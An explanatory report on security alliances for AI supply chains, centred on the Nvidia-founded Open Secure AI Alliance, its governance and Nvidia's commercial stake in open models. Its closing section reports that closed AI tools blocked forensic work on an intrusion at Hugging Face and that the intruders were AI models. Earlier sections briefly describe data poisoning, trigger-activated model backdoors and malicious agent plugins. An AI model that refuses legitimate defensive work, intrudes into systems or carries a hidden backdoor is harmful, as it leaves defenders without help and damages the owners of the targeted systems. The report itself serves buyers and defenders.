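# Industry Security Alliances for AI Supply Chains: What They Can and Cannot Guarantee When Hardware Vendors Lead Them

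## What an AI supply chain contains and what a security guarantee is

An AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system: chips, the firmware and drivers that run them, software libraries, training data, model weights and agent software. A security alliance is a group of organisations, often competitors, that jointly produce security tools, specifications, guidance or incident reports. The largest recent one, the Open Secure AI Alliance, began in July 2026 under the chip maker Nvidia and moved in September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects (Techzine, *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*). To judge what a supplier's membership in such an alliance means, a buyer needs to know what there is to secure and what would count as securing it.

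### From the chip to the user

Take an AI agent that a company uses to handle invoices. It reads incoming mail, looks up orders and proposes payments.

The bottom layer of an AI supply chain is the chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU) from Nvidia or one of a few rivals. Someone with access to the design, the factory or the shipment could alter it before it reaches the data centre. There is little public evidence about this layer. In March 2026, the cyber agencies of eight countries issued joint guidance, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It includes cases of poisoned data, malicious model files and compromised libraries, but none of a tampered AI chip. Such attacks may be rare, or few people may have the means to look for them.

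The chip's vendor normally also writes the firmware, the small program stored on the device that starts it and controls its basic functions. An altered version installed by an attacker runs beneath most of the checks that an operating system can run. The vendor also writes the driver, through which the operating system uses the chip, and a flaw in it can give an attacker control of the whole machine. A driver can also do damage without an attacker. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that an update that changes how the chip does its arithmetic can alter the training of new models and the answers of existing ones at the same time. Higher in the software stack, many firms build on Nvidia's ready-made software images, so when Nvidia patches an image, every job that inherits from it changes too.

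Companies and volunteers publish the libraries that sit above the driver, mostly as open source. Attackers compromised one of these libraries, LiteLLM, which routes requests to many model providers, twice in one year. In March 2026 malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the attack probably came through the security scanner in the project's build process. The company then hardened that process, but on 21 October its release pipeline built, signed and published another malicious version, which stole credentials (LiteLLM, 2026).

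Training data comes from web crawls, data vendors, paid annotators and the logs of earlier systems. An attacker can poison it by planting examples that teach the model something harmful, and the eight agencies report that adversaries already do this. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable attackers, treats outside data much like hardware because both can carry attacks from upstream. It also says that reliably detecting poisoned data is an open research problem.

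Training turns the data into weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The weights come from a model developer, often through Hugging Face, the main public hub for models. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in February 2024 researchers disclosed about a hundred models on that hub that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger switches on the hidden behaviour.

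The harness is the software that makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory and permissions. Here, it lets the model open the mailbox and propose a payment. Companies assemble harnesses from frameworks and plugins that strangers contribute to shared registries. One malicious plugin can reach every agent that automatically installs plugins from the registry, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

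The last part of the supply chain is the hosting service, run by a cloud company, the model's developer or the user's own IT department. Much of the serving software is new and has ordinary weaknesses. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives the example of a server with no login, where a stranger can use up expensive computing time and copy or poison the models.

### Why competitors cooperate

No firm makes all of this or could check all of it. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 widely used open-source projects and found that they declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which pull in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A single company would use only part of that stack, but the count also leaves out chips, firmware and all closed products, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

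Besides the supply chain's size, a second problem is that competing products can share the same flaws. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for serving models, accepted messages over the network without checking who had sent them, and unpacked them with a Python function that can execute code while it unpacks. Anyone who could reach the port could run programs on the server. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly identical code in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, in the open-source servers vLLM and SGLang, and in products from Microsoft and Modular. Some of the code was copied, and the vulnerable SGLang file opens with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Meta issued its fix in October 2024 and Nvidia in May 2025. Microsoft's version, a research framework, was still vulnerable when Oligo published. Oligo sells a product that detects such flaws, which is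 a reason to be cautious about how it characterizes them, but four of the flaws have entries in the public vulnerability register.

Meta's fix did nothing for Nvidia's customers, who stayed exposed for another seven months. This is the honest case for an alliance: what one firm learns about shared code is of immediate use to its competitors, and someone has to pass it on. (In this instance an outside company did that, without an alliance.)

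### Open-weight, closed and open-source models

How much a user can check depends partly on whether the model is open-weight or closed. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer or a partner runs. The company with the invoice agent could keep a copy of an open-weight model and keep using the exact version it had tested. With a closed model, the provider decides which version runs. Cesarano and Monperrus note that if the provider swaps the model without notice, the customer can roll back its own software but not the model.

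A fully open-source model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or enough information about the data for a skilled outsider to build something equivalent. Many open-weight developers publish the weights without the training code or this information about the data. This limits the security checks that outsiders can do. Someone with the weights can test how the model behaves, but they also need the training data to look for poisoned examples that caused that behavior.

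The case for open-source software applies only partly to open models, though people who argue for open models often borrow it. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) credits open source's success to the fact that anyone can inspect it. A programmer can work out what source code does by reading it, but nobody can work out what a model does by inspecting its weights alone, as Cesarano and Monperrus stress. The analogy does hold for the harness, which is ordinary code. A firm can run an open harness around a closed model, or a closed harness around an open one.

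### A ladder of assurance

A security guarantee has three parts: a stated security property, someone who checks it, and a consequence if it fails. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a presentation from the US standards agency NIST, covers the first two with four questions: how the product should perform, how we know that it does, who says so, and what assurance there is that it will still do so next week. The third part needs a fifth question, which is what happens to whoever made the claim if it was false.

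Promises about AI security differ mostly in how many of these questions have an answer. From weakest to strongest:

1. A statement of intent. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, the launch announcement of July 2026, has the alliance working to fix and disclose vulnerabilities with open technologies. Nobody checks a sentence like that. If nothing comes of it, the signatories lose a little reputation.
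2. A shared tool. Nvidia has released NOOA, a research framework meant to make an agent's behaviour easier to test and audit. The user does the checking, by reading and running the code. The user usually bears the loss as well, since open-source licences tend to disclaim liability.
3. A written specification. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which is to supply testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for AI systems. A specification settles what someone ought to check, but on the day it appears no product has passed anything. If it turns out to be a bad one, its drafters revise it.
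4. Self-declared conformity. The supplier compares its own product with the specification and declares a match. OpenChain's *CRA Checklist RC1* helps firms do this for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. OpenChain calls the result self-certification, although in the usage of the Standards Portal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* only a third party can certify. A false declaration may cost the supplier no more than a correction, unless a contract or a law stands behind it.
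5. An independent test. An outside body examines the product or the company. If it finds a failure it reports one, and what follows depends on who reads the report.
6. A contractual warranty. The supplier promises one particular buyer that the product has a property, and accepts liability. The buyer checks, if the contract gives it the means: NCSC New Zealand and its partner agencies advise buyers to write in audit rights and continuity requirements. On failure the buyer can claim damages or leave, within whatever limits the contract sets.
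7. A legal duty. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has obliged manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, with the full product rules to follow in December 2027. Public authorities do the checking and can impose penalties.

The order reflects who has to answer for a failure, not how much security each rung delivers. A good free tool can prevent more break-ins than a warranty with a low cap, and a duty to report an attack does not stop it. The rungs can also combine. The law firm BCLP explains in *The Cyber Resilience Act is rewriting the rules of digital products safety* that makers of standard products may assess themselves under the Act, which combines a weak check with a strong consequence.

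Independent testing varies more than any other rung. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of leading AI developers. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months with roughly the same access to the model as the public, and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. The paper roughly estimates the price at $300,000 to $600,000. The second level takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. The third would give auditors years of access to everything, but would still miss a compromised hardware supply chain. Only the fourth includes taking sample chips apart to look for tampering, and the paper judged that level infeasible as of January 2026. An independent audit therefore currently provides little assurance about the chip.

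The scope of a guarantee matters as much as its rung. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) gives the example of a coffee pot tested against a standard that covers only the cord. A pass does not show that the pot is electrically safe, because nobody has tested the heating element. Scope also matters when reading the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*, which lists seven layers to secure, from the model down to hardware identity and protected keys. The list describes an agent while it is running and does not include training data.

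### What membership shows

Most of what alliances produce belongs on the first three rungs. The Open Secure AI Alliance invites members to contribute tools, models and research and to work on shared standards, and its scheme for exchanging incident reports is so far a proposal open for comment. The older Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) publishes guidance, design patterns and a map of risks. It is also working on a checklist and scorecard that firms could use to assess themselves, which would reach the fourth rung. Alliances probably stay on the lower rungs because they give their work away and so have no contract with the people who use it, and because few companies would accept liability for a rival's product.

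The alliances are designed to be easy to join. CoSAI opens its technical work to any developer for free. The Open Secure AI Alliance welcomes industry, researchers and governments, and its invitation mentions no review of members' products. Membership is therefore not evidence that a member's products are secure or insecure. Nvidia and Microsoft are inaugural partners, and software from both had the flaw that Oligo found. Only one of them had fixed it at the time of publication. Meta, which patched first, does not appear on the Linux Foundation's list of inaugural partners.

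An alliance's specification can still become part of a stronger guarantee if a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator adopts it. The buyer or regulator then checks compliance and imposes consequences for failure, which the alliance did not do.

Anyone weighing an alliance's backing can put these questions to it, in this order:

1. Who decides, and can the other members outvote the lead vendor, the company that started the alliance or has most influence in it?
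2. What does the lead vendor gain if the alliance succeeds?
3. How did earlier voluntary schemes in other industries turn out?
4. What do signatures, provenance records and other software and model safeguards prove?
5. Who checks the hardware, and on whose word does that check rest?
6. Will members report their own incidents and near misses, and to whom?
7. What evidence is there that open models help defenders?
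8. What do the same models give attackers?
9. Which protections have to come from contracts, testing and law?
10. With those in place, how much does the alliance's backing add?

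## Finding out who decides in an alliance

An alliance's charter sets the rules for its membership, votes, money and decisions, so it determines whether the other members can outvote a lead vendor. Launch announcements are little help, because nearly every alliance describes itself as open. The charter of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an alliance inside the Linux Foundation that works on the security of open-source software in general, is a good one to practise reading.

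### How to read a charter

A good place to start is who may join an alliance and what members get. OpenSSF's *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) lets anyone take part in the technical work, whether or not their employer is a member. A company can therefore send engineers to a working group without paying. Membership fees mostly buy influence over the governing board, which guides the organisation and the funds it raises.

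The Confidential Computing Consortium, another alliance at the Linux Foundation, admits only organisations that already belong to the Foundation, according to the Foundation's participation agreement. A company that wants a vote in the consortium therefore normally pays fees to both, which is a greater burden for a start-up than for Nvidia.

An alliance's funders may or may not control its technical agenda. At OpenSSF, a Technical Advisory Council approves new technical initiatives, and each initiative then runs under its own charter. The working groups, which write guides and specifications, meet in public, so anyone who suspects that a vendor has steered a specification can check the meeting notes.

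Owning the name is separate from controlling the code. The host usually owns the name, so a member that leaves cannot take it. Anyone may copy open-source code and continue developing it under another name. But whoever runs the original repository decides which changes go into the version that most people use, and in many alliances that is still the company that wrote the code.

The hardest thing to find out is usually who can block publication. Under its contributor rules, for instance, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) puts changes to its map of AI risks through a technical review and then a separate community governance step. An arrangement like this can catch mistakes, but a text the engineers consider finished can still be blocked at the second step. A prospective member should therefore ask who decides at that step and whether they have to give reasons.

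Working out who controls a vote takes some arithmetic. In a hypothetical alliance with 120 members and a board of 15, the 12 largest sponsors appoint one director each, the other 108 members elect two between them, and the technical council sends one. A meeting is valid if at least eight directors attend, and an ordinary decision needs a majority of those present.

When all 15 directors attend, a decision needs eight votes. The lead vendor has one vote, so it needs seven allies. The 12 big sponsors can pass a decision even if four of them vote against it. The 108 smaller members make up 90% of the alliance, but their two directors can't block anything on their own. If only eight directors attend, five votes are enough, so a third of the board can make the decision. If changing the charter requires two-thirds of the full board, ten votes pass a change and six block it.

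An alliance can announce that every member has a voice whether it gives a vote to every member or only to each big sponsor. Voting power also depends on whether a corporate group can hold several seats. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat are separate members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, as are Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. A well-drafted charter limits each corporate group to one director.

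The host may also have a veto. OpenSSF's *Participation Agreement* allows the governing board to amend the charter only with the Linux Foundation's approval. This protects small members from a board that wants to rewrite the rules in its own favour, if the host is willing to refuse its largest sponsors.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance since its launch

Nvidia launched the alliance on 27 July 2026. The week before, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the Linux Foundation and others had signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that the launch followed the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performs nearly as well as the best closed models, and that Nvidia failed to persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to join. Nvidia's announcement cited a recent intrusion at Hugging Face, which the company had investigated with an open-weight model.

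The alliance's founding members are hard to identify. The Linux Foundation's announcement on the day of the launch lists 37 names, including Nvidia and the Foundation itself. Nvidia's launch announcement, as it stood in late October, lists 122, all as "inaugural partners". Nvidia evidently kept adding to the list. Amazon is on it, although it joined on 4 August, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, published that day. The label "inaugural partner" therefore does not mean that a firm was there at the start or helped set the alliance's direction.

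By 4 August, the alliance had more than 120 members. It had grown by about ten a day for eight days, which left little time to examine each applicant's security. Most of the members sell technology. A few, such as Capital One, Visa, Uber and DoorDash, are better known as buyers of it, and their interests are probably closer to those of an ordinary customer. The October list includes no university or government agency, although the alliance invites both researchers and governments.

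*NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) covered the absences in *Infosecurity Magazine* the day after the launch. In late October the list still lacked Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors for AI.

These firms probably had different reasons for staying out. According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei stayed out because he was worried about people turning open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. Meta signed the letter in favour of open weights, so it is unlikely to object to them in principle. AMD may not have wanted to join a competitor's project, though Intel also competes with Nvidia in AI chips and did join. A company's absence is weak evidence about an alliance unless the company has explained it.

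On 2 September, Nvidia handed the alliance to the Linux Foundation, which issued a formal press release on 14 September. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the move. He had found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed the alliance, and asked why Nvidia had not gone to the Foundation in the first place. He expects other companies to contribute more readily now that they don't have to see the project as Nvidia's.

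The Open Secure AI Alliance has a new host but does not appear to have published rules for how it is governed. On the day of the move, its website offered a link for joining, an address for membership inquiries and one proposal open for comment. The site did not include a charter, the names of board members, fees or a list of working groups, and a wider search in December 2026 found none of these either. The one working group that Nvidia has described is drafting SAFE, the proposed exchange for incident reports, with contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat.

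The documents may well exist, because OpenSSF and the Confidential Computing Consortium both attach their charters to the agreement that new members sign, and the Open Secure AI Alliance now enrols members through the Linux Foundation's system. A firm considering joining should ask for the charter before signing. Buyers and regulators have no such opportunity, and nobody outside the alliance can currently tell whether the other members can outvote Nvidia.

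### Where the missing companies did join

The closed-model developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the Open Secure AI Alliance, but they belong to other security alliances with Nvidia, so a general refusal to work with Nvidia on security does not explain their absence. One of these alliances is CoSAI, which began in July 2024 as a project of OASIS, a non-profit standards body. *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* names Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as founding premier sponsors, and Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, OpenAI and four smaller companies as further founding sponsors.

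CoSAI has a governing board, a technical steering committee and working groups, which it calls workstreams. According to CoSAI's public repository, the board's two chairs come from Google and Cisco, and the steering committee's two chairs come from IBM and Anthropic. Nvidia is a premier sponsor but holds none of these four posts, which are the most visible in the alliance. Chairs often control what is discussed and when, though they do not decide alone.

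CoSAI's charter (2024) set up three founding workstreams, on the software supply chain of AI systems, preparing defenders for new kinds of attack, and governance. Each was to contribute to a survey of its field by the end of 2024, and a media event to publicise the results was due the following quarter. These commitments are modest but dated, so an outsider can check whether CoSAI met them. The Open Secure AI Alliance's public pages contain no comparable commitments.

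CoSAI gives its sponsors more direct influence over the technical work than OpenSSF does. Its governing board manages the overall technical agenda, whereas OpenSSF's technical council approves new initiatives. CoSAI also advertises "a leadership role" to companies that become members. Sponsors' influence need not distort the results, and firms that pay for guidance may take more care to make it usable. But readers of a CoSAI paper on model signing, for example, should check which sponsors sell signing tools.

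| | Open Secure AI Alliance | CoSAI | OpenSSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Linux Foundation, since September 2026 | OASIS | Linux Foundation |
| Charter | None found | Public | Public |
| Board | None found | Co-chairs from Google and Cisco | Public list of members |
| Technical agenda | No published rule found | Governing board, with a steering committee | Technical Advisory Council approves initiatives |
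| Work open to non-members | Comments on proposals | Yes | Yes |

The companies also belong to Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched on 25 June 2026, a month before Nvidia's alliance. It aims to fix flaws in widely used open-source software, now that AI models can find them faster than volunteer maintainers can repair them. The Linux Foundation (2026) named 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one. They include Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon Web Services, as well as banks and telecoms companies that depend on the software.

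Akrites takes in vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and checks the rest, helps produce a fix, and coordinates when the vulnerability is disclosed. The fix goes back to the project's maintainers, on their terms. If an important package has no active maintainer, Akrites takes on that role. A shared response team does the work, so a maintainer hears from one partner instead of a dozen companies with conflicting patches.

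Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* reports that every Akrites member must lend one to ten engineers and pay a fee in one of three tiers, each with different benefits. With 19 members, the staff could number from 19 to 190. If one company lent ten engineers and all the others lent one, that company would supply 10 of 28, more than a third of the staff. It might have no larger a formal vote than any other member, but its engineers would handle many of the reports and write many of the fixes.

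Akrites also shows how much can depend on who controls publication. It follows the usual practice of keeping flaws confidential until a fix is ready, because attackers could use an early announcement to find them. Jonathan Corbet, a veteran Linux journalist, doubts that this still works. He argues that if a language model can find a flaw, so can other people with language models, and keeping it secret may only slow down the repair. He is probably right about flaws that any current model can find in a single pass. An embargo should still give maintainers some time to fix flaws that take skill and a lot of computing to find.

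A second worry, raised on a mailing list run by the security project Openwall (2026), was that Akrites would create a parallel system for handling vulnerabilities. The existing system includes a private list through which makers of Linux distributions receive fixes early. Akrites answered that it would use established disclosure processes. A company outside the group still has reason to ask who learns of a flaw before the public does, because members whose engineers work on the response team will presumably know early, and a competitor without a seat may not.

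### What a neutral host changes

A neutral host is a non-profit body that holds an alliance's legal, financial and procedural framework. Hosting by the Linux Foundation is a real change for the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance's website now carries the foundation's copyright notice and trademark policy, which suggests that Nvidia no longer controls the name. The alliance can continue if Nvidia loses interest. The host also supplies routine rules and procedures that a new group would otherwise have to create, including an antitrust policy. Such a policy matters when competitors meet, because discussion of a shared standard can turn into discussion of prices or whom to exclude.

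The members still supply the engineers and the code, however, and several of them are building on Nvidia's technology. Nvidia's contributions include OpenShell, software that restricts what an agent can see and do. Cisco's contribution, DefenseClaw, runs on top of OpenShell, and Okta is working on ways for agents inside OpenShell to connect safely to business applications. CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's open models for its own security product. These may be sound technical choices, but together they mean that a decision by Nvidia about OpenShell or its models affects the other members' work, whether or not the alliance votes on it.

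A company that "contributes" a tool to an alliance may or may not give up control of it. Hugging Face offered Safetensors, a file format that stores model weights without executable code, to the PyTorch Foundation, another body hosted by the Linux Foundation. Such a transfer puts the project under the foundation's rules. Most of the tools that Nvidia lists as contributions to the alliance are open-source projects that their makers have published, and its announcements don't indicate that the makers gave up control. An alliance vote could not force Nvidia to accept a change to OpenShell. Members could copy the code and maintain their own version if they had the engineers to do it.

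The companies that fund an alliance's work can be quite different from the ones in the headlines. In March 2026, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million for open-source security, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). These donors represent five corporate groups, since Google owns Google DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub. Nvidia was not among the donors. OpenSSF manages the money together with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for security audits and for experts to work inside open-source projects. The sum is large for Alpha-Omega, whose grants until then totaled just over $20 million.

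Alpha-Omega later provided the seed money for Akrites, and Nvidia's launch announcement describes the Open Secure AI Alliance as building on Akrites and OpenSSF. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are best known for closed models and are not on the alliance's member list, have therefore helped pay for the work it builds on. Their funding makes it harder to present open-source security as a cause that only open-model companies support. Nvidia contributes too, as a founding member of Akrites, which requires its members to provide engineers and pay fees.

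The donors had their own reasons to give. The grants are meant to help maintainers handle a flood of AI-generated vulnerability reports, and Amazon's Stormy Peters acknowledged that advanced models had created the problem. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that grant money alone would not solve it. He looked to OpenSSF's staff and projects, which can help maintainers sort the reports. The announcement describes no role for donors in choosing which projects receive funds, but a prospective grantee might still want to know who sits on the committee.

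The Linux Foundation, as host, has its own interests too, because it depends on companies that want to work together through it. Several of the largest belong to many of its projects at once. The projects also share staff. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, took the same post at Akrites in June. This overlap makes coordination easier, but it also means that a complaint about one project may go to someone who helps run another.

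An organisation that is neutral between companies can still take sides on policy. The Linux Foundation signed the July letter on open weights alongside Nvidia, and its own announcement urged policymakers to treat open models as defensive assets. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) quotes the Foundation's description of AI security as "a shared challenge" that calls for cooperation across vendors. That may be a fair promise to Nvidia's competitors. But the alliance also invites its members to help shape guidance for regulators, and its founder and host had both taken a side on open-weight models before the alliance existed.

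## Tracing what the lead vendor gains

A vendor that leads an alliance also has its own commercial interests. Nvidia's are fairly easy to trace because it publishes quarterly accounts and gets most of its revenue from AI chips and systems. It gains when models are cheap and heavily used.

### How cheap models sell chips

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. If one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. A company that makes its money on ink therefore wants printers to be cheap, and may even sell them at a loss. Likewise, a company that makes its money on chips wants AI models to be cheap.

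Here is a toy example with invented numbers. A company has a fixed AI budget of $100,000 a month. It pays the developer of a closed model $1 per task. The developer spends 30 cents of that on the chips that run the model and keeps the other 70 cents. The company then switches to an open-weight model, which is free to download and does the tasks equally well. A hosting firm charges 40 cents per task to run it, spending 30 cents on chips and keeping 10 cents.

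| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| Tasks per month | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Model developer receives | $70,000 | $0 |
| Hosting firm receives | none involved | $25,000 |
| Spending on chips | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The company spends what it did before, but two and a half times as much of it goes on chips.

That result depends on the assumptions. If the company has only 100,000 tasks to do, it spends $40,000, keeps $60,000, and the chip maker gains nothing. Open models may also need less computing per task. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites MIT researchers who found that open models cost 87% less on average. At 13 cents a task, the company would have to run 2.3 times as many tasks as before to keep chip spending level, even if all 13 cents went on chips. The same researchers put open models at only about 20% of use, so many customers evidently don't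 regard them as equal substitutes.

The example also leaves out what the closed developer does with its 70 cents. If it spends 50 of them on chips to train its next model, then $80,000 of the monthly budget went to chips before the switch and $75,000 afterwards, a small loss for the chip maker. With a fixed budget, the chip maker's revenue depends only on how much of each dollar ends up being spent on chips. Closed developers buy a great many chips, so Nvidia does not automatically gain when a customer leaves one of them.

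Nvidia's gain also depends on whose chips run the models. According to Axios' *Why Nvidia bankrolls its rivals*, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all developing their own AI chips, and OpenAI has released one for answering queries, though it still trains its models on Nvidia's. When customers pay for a closed model that runs on its developer's own chips, little of that money reaches Nvidia. An open-weight model can run on Nvidia's chips, but usually on a competitor's too. Jay Goldberg, an analyst who recommends selling Nvidia's shares, told Axios that the company "does not have a lock" on the market for running finished models. Cheap models benefit every chip maker, which probably helps explain why AMD and Intel also support open weights.

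### What the accounts show

In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion (93%) from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8%. At that margin, a 1% increase in the quarter's sales would add roughly $870 million of gross profit.

Nvidia itself has linked open models to chip sales. In the previous quarter's results, founder Jensen Huang listed "a thriving open-model ecosystem" among the reasons demand was accelerating. Earlier in the year, the company told investors that hosting firms had cut the cost of AI up to tenfold by running open models on its Blackwell chips.

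The accounts don't show how much revenue open models bring in. The closest evidence is in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which splits data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from the very largest cloud companies and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. Sales to the second group nearly tripled in a year, while sales to the first grew by about 70%. Smaller buyers are less likely to design chips or train large models of their own, so they are natural customers for open weights. But AI clouds also rent capacity to closed developers, so the figures are consistent with the theory but don't prove it.

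Nvidia is under some pressure to keep its customers buying because it has so much on order from its suppliers. Its commitments to them rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter, and now exceed nine months of revenue at the current rate.

Nvidia's spending on open models is harder to determine, because the summary of its results doesn't list it separately. Total operating expenses for the quarter, which include chip research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion, or 8% of revenue. If Nvidia includes model development in that total, as companies normally do, it spent less than that on open models, and probably much less. Nvidia can afford to give models away on a scale that would ruin a company whose only product was models. By Huang's count, it has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face.

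### Nvidia's money among the members

Nvidia also invests in the companies that use its chips. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that its purchases of other companies' shares grew nearly twelvefold in a year. Nvidia had also guaranteed $118 billion of other organisations' credit, mostly for one data-centre project in Ohio, and had future commitments of $32 billion to small cloud firms that buy its chips and rent them out. The analyst James Kisner told Osmonbekov that a cynic could say Nvidia was generating its own demand. He added that if spending on AI slows, Nvidia would lose from both lower sales and falling share prices.

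Some of this money has gone to members of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia owns shares in Intel, according to its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. On 3 September, the day after handing the alliance to the Linux Foundation, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy another member, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion.

The Hugging Face purchase matters more for the alliance. Hugging Face is helping to draft the SAFE incident exchange, and more than 200,000 companies use its hub, so it would be well placed to notice a serious flaw in Nvidia's software and warn people. Once the sale goes through, its staff would be warning people about their owner's product. They might well do it anyway, but outsiders would have less reason to count on it.

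In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder, continue to support other makers' chips, and never require Nvidia's. These promises are specific, and developers could quickly tell if Nvidia broke the last one. Gradual favoritism would be harder to spot, such as new features that reach Nvidia's chips a few months before other makers' chips. The announcement names no outside body to check for this and no penalty, so for now it is a statement of intent.

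However, Nvidia's investments do not seem to make AI labs agree with it. It has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither has joined the alliance. These investments also give Nvidia a reason not to want closed developers to fail. According to research cited by Axios from PitchBook, which tracks private investment, Nvidia invests in several AI labs because it doesn't care which of them wins as long as they buy its chips. That fits the alliance's launch announcement, which calls for both closed and open models.

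### What the alliance and the open letter ask of lawmakers

In a section of the launch announcement addressed to policymakers, Nvidia asks them to recognise open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and warns against blanket restrictions on the most capable open models. It also wants governments and companies to pay for shared datasets, evaluation frameworks, attack simulators and tools for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Elsewhere in the announcement, Nvidia accepts the need for clear rules against malicious misuse and for rigorous evaluation, but it does not explain who should evaluate a model or what should happen if the model fails.

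Three days earlier came the open letter that Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Huang was one of its authors. It is mostly about economics: only two of its ten paragraphs deal with safety or security. The letter asks policymakers to

- expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers,
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks,
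- avoid premature restrictions on open models, and
- leave room for distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another.

The letter concedes that unlawful distillation of closed models is a real problem, but calls for targeted laws and contracts to address it.

Nvidia would gain from all four. Some of the public money for computing power would be spent on chips. Distillation makes good open models cheaper to build, largely at the expense of the developers whose models are imitated. Restrictions on open models could also reduce Nvidia's sales, because it makes money when an American company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its chips, even though its forecast for the next quarter includes no revenue from data-centre chips in China. Such models have surged in popularity, and the Trump administration was debating how to respond to them when the letter came out, according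 to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

About 270 organisations signed. They include the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, cloud firms that rent out chips, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Most of them sell something that cheap models would make more valuable. The Linux Foundation and the non-profits Mozilla and EleutherAI also signed.

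Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although most of what they offer is closed. Anthropic did not sign. So Google, OpenAI, AMD and Meta all publicly back open weights but stayed out of the alliance.

### Where a conflict of interest would show

Nvidia's commercial interest in open models is well documented. There is little evidence on whether that interest has distorted the alliance's work, partly because the alliance is only four months old.

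An alliance could examine every layer of the supply chain except the ones its lead vendor makes. The clearest sign would be the alliance rejecting a proposal to examine Nvidia's firmware or drivers, or repeatedly leaving them out of its work plan while flaws in them accumulated. The only evidence so far is that two announcements omit chips, firmware and drivers when listing the parts of an agent that need securing. The launch announcement lists identity, permissions, harnesses, guardrails, logs and evaluation, and Nvidia's August announcement repeats most of these. The alliance's website does include hardware identity and protected keys, but those help to establish which machine is running, and a machine with a known identity can still have a faulty driver. The omission could simply reflect the alliance's focus on agents, which are mostly software. Nothing public suggests that anyone has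 asked to examine Nvidia's products and been refused.

The alliance could also be selective about which flaws it publicises. Testing this would require comparing how quickly and prominently it reports flaws in products from Nvidia, other members and companies outside the alliance, but there are not yet enough reports to compare. The launch announcement describes one incident, the intrusion at Hugging Face, and the details it includes favour open models. In its account, closed AI tools blocked the forensic work, and an open-weight model then analysed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

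But the announcement omits a fact that would have further strengthened its case. The intruders were closed models made by OpenAI, as Semafor reported on the day of the launch. Nvidia may have been polite, or it may not have wanted to embarrass a large customer in which it holds a stake. Either way, the omission suggests that Nvidia wasn't set on discrediting closed models, though it could reflect a different bias, towards sparing important customers.

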